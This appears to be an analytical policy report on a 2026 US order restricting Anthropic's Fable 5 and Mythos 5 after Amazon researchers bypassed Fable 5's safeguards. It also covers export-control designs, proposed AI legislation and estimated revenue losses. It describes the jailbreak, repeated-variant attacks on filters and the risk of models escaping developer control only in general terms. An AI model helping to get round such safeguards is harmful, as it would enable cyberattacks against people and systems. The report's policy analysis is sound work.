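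### How serious was the bypass?

On the day of the order, Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In its later tests, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the code that demonstrated an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

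Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers in Amazon's report had asked the questions that people defending a system normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. But Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, and it ran the comparison tests itself. Its first statement also did not mention the attack code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June.

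Officials gave a much more serious account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is useful support because it comes from the department that issued the order, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

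Anthropic's comparison with other models did not address part of what worried the administration. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could in principle expose Mythos 5's capabilities, whereas a bypass of GPT-5.5's can at worst expose its own. On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this bypass did little damage. Officials had reason to worry about the next one, and Anthropic had said that nobody could make a model's safeguards perfect. But one narrow bypass was weak evidence that a serious one was close.

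The government may also have had reasons it did not share with Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, which might allow the group to distill the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass, and that the company blocks access from inside China. If officials did have such intelligence, Amodei addressed only part of their case on Friday afternoon.

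### The suspicion of political motive

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, and some people suspected that the order was political punishment. In October 2025, Sacks had accused the company of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After the order, he wrote that it was not connected with the earlier disputes.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials might have skipped a review to hurt Anthropic or because they thought they were facing an emergency, so the order's unusual speed does not establish their motive. A warning from one of Anthropic's investors led to the order, and the administration put pressure on OpenAI two weeks later. Both facts count against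 a purely political explanation. Past hostility could still have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic's assurances, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### From the shutdown to the return of service

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Cairncross and Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a more achievable deal, which included a shared method for judging how dangerous a bypass is.

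On Friday 26 June, Lutnick eased the order in a letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

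Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed blocked. This makes sense if the main danger was unknown users. The government could check 100 organisations by name, but not the millions of people who might sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own apps and API, and the company said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as it could.

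### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic published a new safeguard and a set of commitments when the government lifted the controls:

- It trained a classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and said this blocked it in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic tells the user.
- Government testers will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
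- The company will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order created.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and give the government a "significant" amount of computing power for testing, though it did not say how much.
- It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

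It is unclear which of these commitments the government required. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases". When he lifted the controls four days later, the stated reason was a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that officials did not explain what had changed their minds. Some of the commitments extended existing work, since Anthropic had been giving government partners models to test before release for nearly two years. The promise of computing power was probably a bigger concession, because Anthropic was short of chips.

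Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. That measure builds in Anthropic's main argument from June, that officials should compare a bypass with what other models already offer. Officials were worried about the power of the model behind the safeguards, which the draft does not directly score.

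### What stayed restricted

After 30 June no licence requirement applied to Mythos 5, at home or abroad. Anthropic still restored it only for the American organisations approved on 26 June, and other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, had to wait. A foreign bank still without Mythos 5 in July was held up by Anthropic's own caution and its understanding with officials, not by an export control.

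Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests than the old one. Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would go to Opus 4.8 until it improved the system. Subscribers also lost part of their original offer, since the shutdown took up most of the launch period in which their plans were to include Fable 5. After the model returned, most paid plans included it for one more week, for up to half of the weekly usage limit, before users had to pay extra.

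### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process without receiving an order. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

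The request came from Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the two offices acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

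The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the order on Mythos 5. It covered all three versions, including the mid-priced Terra. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public, but also reports that all three versions had improved at security tasks. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

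OpenAI started widening the preview worldwide about 11 days later, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) confirms that the models became generally available on 9 July. The limit therefore lasted 13 days, while Anthropic's customers went almost 19 days without Fable 5. The delay interrupted none of the work of OpenAI's customers because they had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

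The administration has described its role inconsistently. In June an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. In July, after the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The July statement matches the text of the executive order, but the June one better describes what happened to OpenAI.

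## What export controls on models could prevent, and whether governments should impose them

Supporters of export controls on AI models usually want to prevent four harms. A hostile state could use a model over the internet to attack computer systems. It could also steal the weights, copy the model's abilities by distillation, or catch up with the country that built it. A ban on foreign users, like the one in June, gives some protection against remote attacks and distillation, but it does little to prevent theft and could shorten the national lead it is meant to protect.

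### Cyberattacks through remote access

A model like Mythos 5 can read a program's code, find a flaw and write an attack that uses it. A military hacking unit with such a model could attack more targets with fewer skilled people. To prevent that, the developer has to keep the unit from getting an account, or notice what the unit is doing and cut off its access.

Nationality is a poor way to find these users. Almost all foreigners are harmless, and a professional hacking unit can rent a server in Virginia, set up a front company or use an American's stolen login. A ban on foreigners would stop only careless units unless the developer checked every user's documents. Anthropic already blocked connections from China, so anyone using Claude there was hiding their location. The ban would not affect American criminals. The June order ended remote misuse of Fable 5 only because Anthropic switched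 the model off for everyone.

There is good evidence that capable models can help attackers. A report of 29 October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. A fix can appear in Firefox's public code before users receive the update, so an attacker can use it to identify the flaw and attack users in the meantime. GLM 5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox, for a few thousand dollars at most, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Officials were right to worry about this kind of ability, but an American order to an American company could not have stopped anyone from using GLM 5.3.

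### Theft of model weights

Thieves will ignore a licence requirement, but export controls on model weights can make theft harder by stopping developers and cloud companies from keeping copies in poorly guarded foreign data centres. This was part of the purpose of the AI Diffusion Rule. Controls can also keep foreign employees away from the weights, although American employees can steal them too.

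The June order did almost nothing to prevent theft of Fable 5's weights. The shutdown cut off customers' access to the model but did not change how hard the weights were to steal.

Better security protects model weights more directly than export controls do, and a government can require it without checking anyone's nationality. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards, hire people to try to break in, and work with the government against the most capable attackers. Developers would have to pay for these measures but would not lose customers because of them.

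### Distillation by foreign rivals

A rival that wants to distill a model has to collect a very large number of its answers. The developer can look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions and find out who is behind the biggest ones. Identity checks should work better against distillers than against hackers, because a distiller needs far more use than one stolen account can provide. A customer's connection to a rival laboratory matters much more than its citizenship, since a laboratory in Beijing can buy answers through a reseller in Texas.

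Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude, but it is unclear how much of the progress in Chinese models comes from copying. If the share is large, controls on access could slow the rivals' next models as well as delay misuse. This may be the best argument for controlling remote access. It favours permanently monitoring heavy users over a sudden ban, because a ban cannot take back answers that a rival has already collected.

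### Loss of a national lead

An export control on models protects a country's lead only if it denies a rival something the rival needs to catch up. That could be the model's weights, its answers for use in training another model (distillation), or its help with the rival's own research. Research help will matter more as AI does a larger share of AI research. But a worldwide ban also cuts off users such as French banks and Canadian hospitals, and excluding them does not slow a laboratory in China.

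The ban can also weaken the lead by persuading allies to look for other suppliers. Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited Mythos and Fable as a case of "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Earlier that month, the European Union had launched a plan to depend less on foreign technology suppliers, and the order gave that plan new force. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would make an attractive back-up for some uses. He also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that affect allies too.

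Amodei wants to protect the American lead mainly by restricting chips. In his November 2026 essay he supported three chip bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Restricting chips suits Anthropic, which sells models, not chips. There is also a practical argument for it, since a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make, while a determined foreigner can reach a model from any computer.

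### How many months a control could buy

A control on one model achieves little if people can get the same ability elsewhere, as Congress recognised in the 2018 Act. For AI, the alternatives are competitors' closed models, which the same government may be able to control, and open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. The difference in ability is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

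Other estimates of the lag are quite different. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds a lag of 2 to 3.5 months, down from almost 10 around December 2024. That comparison ends with GLM-5.2, an older model than the one used in the Firefox tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to new work such as finding an unknown flaw.

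Four months is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the lag, within a range of about two to ten. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so a four-month lag would mean an open-weight model of similar general ability arrives in early October. The full range runs from August 2026 to April 2027. None of these indexes measures hacking alone, so an open-weight model could catch up on that skill earlier or later than these dates.

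A control that starts late gains less time than the full lag. Anthropic had been giving Mythos Preview to selected partners since April. If that model already had most of Mythos 5's skill, the four months were half over when Lutnick sent his letter. The order gained no time on the specific flaws in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7 had also found them in Anthropic's tests.

Competitors with closed models can shorten the delay even more. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, a model reportedly comparable to Mythos, to everyone on 26 June as planned, the order against Anthropic would have kept models that capable off the open market for only two weeks. This helps explain why officials asked OpenAI to wait. To get the full four-month delay, a government has to restrict every domestic developer at that level, including any that reach it during the delay.

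The administration can fairly answer that even a short delay is worth having, because a few months would let banks and power companies repair flaws before attackers have a tool for finding them. But the June order took that tool away from the people who would make the repairs.

### What defenders and allies lose

Finding a flaw to fix it is largely the same work as finding one to attack it. A hospital's software supplier might use Mythos 5 to search its code over a weekend and send out fixes on Monday. During the shutdown, it would have had to use a weaker model, hire more people or leave some flaws in place.

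Security professionals made this their main complaint in their open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. They accused the government of having "taken the best models away from defenders", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". He thinks defenders should assume that attackers already have frontier models or ones almost as good. That assumption is sensible for someone protecting a power station, but it isn't evidence that attackers have such models.

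The letter's two main arguments also weaken each other. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories accepted that the models could find flaws and write working attacks, but said such abilities were far from unique. Defenders lost little if other models are just as good, because they could have switched to one of them. If Anthropic's models are much better, defenders lost more, but the danger from attackers is also greater.

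The argument is strongest for Mythos 5, because the ban took full hacking abilities away from known defenders, while an anonymous attacker could only use Fable 5 for what its safeguards allowed. The government seems to have accepted similar reasoning when it restored Mythos 5 first.

Foreign defenders did worse, although they often protect things that Americans depend on. If a Japanese company finds a flaw in a common web server, an American hospital can repair it too. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an expert said the decision would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. The order's wording also covered the staff of foreign government laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the order its British researchers would have needed a licence to check a repair.

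### Nationality bans and four other designs

Governments have several other ways to control a model, and most of them can work together.

| Design | What decides access | Harm it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality ban | Each user's citizenship or residence status | Open use by foreign governments | Spies can pose as Americans, and harmless foreigners lose access |
| Capability threshold | How well the model does at dangerous tasks | Any of the four, since it only selects which models to control | Tests are imprecise, and the right level keeps changing |
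| Customer checks | Who the customer is and what it wants to do | Cyberattacks and distillation | Slow and expensive for millions of users |
| Pre-release testing | Results of tests before launch | Cyberattacks | Testers miss some bypasses |
| Staged release | Whether the customer is a trusted defender | Cyberattacks | The advantage lasts only until others catch up |

The one real advantage of a nationality ban is that officials can write it quickly, without measuring anything. The other designs need tests, staff and agreement on what is dangerous. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary policies, found that governments still disagree about key definitions and which models to cover.

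Pre-release testing is useful, but it can't guarantee safety. Anthropic said that it, the US government, the British institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Nobody found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but Amazon's researchers then found a narrow one within days. A workable rule therefore has to specify how serious a bypass must be before the government steps in. The draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners is meant to measure that seriousness.

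Staged release makes the best use of a four-month lag, because defenders get the strongest model first and fix the flaws they find, while the public gets it later with more safeguards. Anthropic did this by choice with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it at the government's request with GPT-5.6. The approach favours large organisations, because a developer can check 100 banks and power companies much more easily than every small firm that writes software for them.

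For remote access, staged release with customer checks does nearly everything a nationality ban is supposed to do, without shutting out allied defenders. For weights, restricting where companies keep copies and setting security standards addresses the danger much better than a nationality ban. Such a ban makes sense mainly as an emergency measure while officials find out what has happened.

### The Commerce Department's case for acting first

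The argument for the June order depends less on Amazon's discovery than on what could have followed it. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards. Someone then got around those safeguards in the model's first week on sale. Officials can lift a ban imposed by mistake, as they did, but if they wait and a foreign service uses the model to break into a power grid, they cannot undo the attack.

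But that reasoning would justify a ban on almost any capable model, because testers can find some way to bypass the safeguards on all of them. Anthropic said on the night of the order that the same standard would effectively stop every developer from releasing new frontier models. The argument also works only if the banned model gives attackers something they couldn't already get, and Commerce never publicly explained what that was.

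Just Security pointed out that private one-off orders may be the only tool Commerce can use unless the government is willing to consider wider safety rules for AI. It also suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat, how a company could fix it, and whether other models had the same problem. That would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, because they could have checked their own models before officials contacted them.

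Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In his June essay, Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's authority to ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

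The obvious objection is that aircraft certification takes years, while a serious bypass could spread over the internet in an afternoon. A statute could therefore allow a short emergency order that lapses unless officials show their evidence to a judge or an independent panel. Officials could still act quickly, but they could not leave a company waiting for 18 days without published reasons.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

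In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill was less strict than many people expected from a company that had asked for regulation. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

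Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer and its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also reports that Charlie Bullock of the research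 group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits, because the draft set no standards for them and let them certify themselves.

The draft would also have overridden frontier AI laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. According to The Decoder, the company had argued in June that Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. The October draft does not appear to meet that test. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would set standards for evaluators and require them to have licences. However, he considers Anthropic's provisions on company security an improvement.

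Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained the proposals it had been making openly since June, and called them sensible. The court requirement is also defensible, because the government had just shut down two of the company's products with a letter that gave no details, and a developer would naturally want a judge to see the evidence first. The handful of minor, known flaws in Amazon's report would probably not have met the draft's test for blocking Fable 5. But the test could also protect a developer whose model was dangerous, if officials could not prove that the disaster was imminent.

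After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company's head of federal affairs also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Amodei's November proposals

Six weeks later Amodei went much further than the draft. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave five principles for a law on frontier AI:

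- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release or even a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A developer would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one.
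- An agency could hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

In this plan an agency decides through a defined administrative process, whereas the October draft left the decision to a court. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes the blocking power and the capability limits together as close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a model even without imminent danger.

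The five principles apply to what the developer builds and how it tests the result, whatever the user's nationality, so a German customer and an American one would get the model on the same day. They also include models that a company uses only internally, which a ban on exports to customers does not cover.

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies use to keep out smaller ones. The argument, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is that the rules impose fixed costs that a big laboratory with one family of models can easily pay, but that the many small companies adapting models for particular businesses cannot. If, hypothetically, testing a model cost $5 million, Anthropic could pay for it with about 0.03% of its third-quarter revenue,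 while a start-up that had raised $50 million would spend a tenth of its funding.

The October draft is a good example of Sacks's concern that regulation would reach beyond Big Tech. It classed any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is a tenth of the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, and 30,000 chips could reach it in about four days. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will pass it every year.

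The plan's supporters can answer that lawmakers could set a higher limit or measure dangerous abilities directly, the latter being the option preferred in the November essay. A limit based on ability would exempt a small company's model for sorting invoices, however much compute went into it. Safety advocates add that small models can be dangerous too, particularly ones that anybody can download and change. And a company trying only to protect its business would probably not propose letting the government stop its training runs. But Anthropic could gain from the rules it proposes and still be right about the danger, so lawmakers have to judge each rule by its effects.

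Any such law would also have to pass Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that a bill would then have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a modest law that deals with the main dangers without slowing innovation. If Congress passes nothing, Commerce's export powers will remain the most readily available tool.

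### The case for stricter licensing

Some researchers think that even the November plan is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day wait as an experiment. Keeping it up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

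Lifland believes that making highly advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block individual models, because officials cannot yet reliably judge which models are safe. Lifland still supports giving the government power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

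This position fits the size of the danger better than a ban on foreign users does. A model that could escape its developer's control would be dangerous whoever used it, so restricting access by nationality would not address the danger.

The main difficulty with a pause is the short American lead. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in January that China was about six months behind, so a pause of several years by the United States alone would give Chinese developers ample time to overtake. Lifland accepts this and therefore wants an international agreement, but would resume development as slowly as possible if China refused one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay automated AI research by two months, which would use up a third of the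 lead Hassabis described unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

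## How a restriction reduces revenue and company value

A ban costs a developer the sales it loses while the model is unavailable, minus what customers spend on its other models instead. Losses can continue after the ban ends if customers adopt the model slowly, if the conditions for its return are expensive to meet, or if some customers have left for good. The 18-day order probably cost Anthropic between $80 million and $330 million in immediate sales, which is small compared with its revenue of $11.6 billion that quarter. The later losses could be larger, but they are hard to separate from the effects of high prices, new competitors and Anthropic's own rules.

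### Sales lost during the shutdown

An illustrative estimate starts from Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, which averages about $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion over the 18 days of the order. The best public evidence of Fable 5's share of revenue comes from July, when the model was back on sale. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, a letter by the economist Ara Kharazian for Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, reports that Fable 5 made up 11.4% of what Ramp's business customers spent on Anthropic's models. At the same share in June, the order would have put about $262 million of sales at risk.

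Anthropic kept some of that money because its other models stayed on sale. Suppose customers moved 75% of their Fable 5 use to Opus 4.8, at half the price, and took the rest to competitors or put it off:

Lost revenue = $262 million × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = $164 million

That is 1.4% of the quarter's revenue. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true percentage that moved, but it affects the result only weakly.

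| Share of Fable 5 use that moved to the half-price model | Lost revenue | Share of the quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $262 million | 2.3% |
| 50% | $196 million | 1.7% |
| 75% | $164 million | 1.4% |
| 90% | $144 million | 1.2% |
| 100% | $131 million | 1.1% |

Anthropic would have lost half its Fable 5 revenue even if every customer had switched to the older model, which costs half as much. Ramp's figures suggest that this ratio also holds for what businesses actually pay. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on them, so a Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as the average token from the company's other models.

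However, a weaker model may need more tokens to do the same job. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC that early customers were getting better value per task from Fable 5 because it needed fewer attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. If Opus 4.8 used 30% more tokens for the same work, the loss would fall to about $134 million.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

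Anthropic's sales in June were probably well above the quarter's average because the company was growing so quickly. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*. The midpoint is roughly $150 million a day, and using it for June would raise the loss from $164 million to about $192 million.

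But Ramp measured spending on tokens, and customers who pay by usage provided only about four fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Most of the rest came from subscriptions. Subscribers were due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so Anthropic could not have lost usage fees from them before then. Excluding subscriptions brings the estimate back down to about $155 million.

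Fable 5's share of sales is a much bigger source of error. Kharazian thinks the true share was below 11.4%, because the businesses in this sample are somewhat more technical than those in Ramp's usual sample. At half that share, the loss would be about $82 million. But the order may have reduced Fable 5's sales in July. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 23% of the same businesses' spending on OpenAI's models. If Fable 5 would have reached the same share of sales without the order, the loss would be about $330 million, or 2.8% of the quarter's revenue.

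Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers take time to test a new model, so it would probably have sold less in mid-June than in July. Applying a July share therefore probably overstates the sales lost during the shutdown itself. But the shutdown also delayed testing by nearly three weeks, so some of the lost sales would have come later in the summer. If uptake followed the same path 18 days late, the total loss would still be about the same.

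None of these figures includes Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use.

By this method, the order cost Anthropic about $9 million a day. At that rate, it would take about 110 days to lose $1 billion, though Fortune (2026) suggested shortly after the shutdown that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have cost about $127 million a day, because customers would have had no older Claude model to switch to.

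The loss also depends on whether the developer can tell foreign users from American ones. If foreigners would have provided 40% of Fable 5's sales (an invented figure), a ban that affected only them would have cost about $66 million. The developer would have lost the other $98 million because it had no quick way to check which users were American.

Lost revenue can look much more serious as a share of profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. If switching Fable 5 off saved no money, losing $164 million in revenue would have reduced operating profit by about 14%, from $1.14 billion to $974 million. The real reduction was probably much smaller, because Anthropic could use the freed chips for other work.

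### Slower uptake after Fable 5 returned

A business that lost Fable 5 in June had reason to hesitate before relying on it in July. Even slight hesitation could have cost Anthropic more than the shutdown did. If the order had reduced Fable 5's share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by five percentage points, and customers had done that work on a model at half the price, Anthropic would have lost $425 million, more than twice the central estimate of its June loss.

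Kharazian called Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market but found that businesses were not using it much, and attributed this to its price. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and many buyers did not think the extra performance was worth the money.

The gap between the two models' shares is a poor measure of the damage from the order, because the models also differed in price. Sol made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens in Ramp's data and 23% of the spending, so it cost slightly less per token than OpenAI's other models. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Anthropic's other models. Businesses could use Sol for everyday work, but most would save a model as expensive as Fable 5 for their hardest problems even without an export order.

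The order also kept Fable 5 off the market for much of the time when no comparable model was on general sale. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, which would have given Fable 5 a 17-day lead. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and eight in July before GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, so Anthropic lost about six days of its lead. It would have lost two weeks if officials had not also delayed OpenAI's release.

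The legal work of complying with a restriction may have put off some buyers. Companies had to control which employees and programs could use a restricted model, and Greenberg Traurig expected this burden to affect the adoption of future frontier models too. Customers did not need such controls for Fable 5 when it came back, because the licence requirement had ended. A cautious company might still have preferred a weaker model that officials were unlikely to restrict.

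### Anthropic's data-retention rule

Some of the businesses that avoided Fable 5 may have done so because of their own privacy rules. Anthropic offers certain organisations "zero data retention", which means it does not store their prompts or the model's answers. It would not offer this for Fable 5, so organisations that wanted the model had to let Anthropic or their cloud provider keep their prompts and its answers for 30 days.

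Anthropic imposed the data retention rule on its own initiative, not as a condition of lifting the export order. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule took effect on 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched and three days before Lutnick's letter. The company wanted to catch attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through.

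To limit the intrusion, Anthropic let its staff read a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing, and it normally deleted the data after 30 days. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google kept the stored data within that provider's cloud. But businesses still had to change their settings and perhaps get approval from their lawyers, and those with zero retention on Microsoft's cloud had to set up a separate subscription.

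The rule affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention. These probably included many banks, hospitals and law firms, which can be very large customers. The rule made no difference to individual subscribers or to businesses whose data Anthropic already stored.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement that would store the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, healthcare and law helped design it. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

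The original rule was therefore in full force for about two thirds of the third quarter, including all of July, when Ramp measured Fable 5's share. The rule probably caused some of the weak uptake that people might blame on the export order. Fable 5's share of spending after 1 September would help separate the two effects, because a recovery among banks and hospitals would suggest that data storage had been the main obstacle.

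### The cost of the conditions for return

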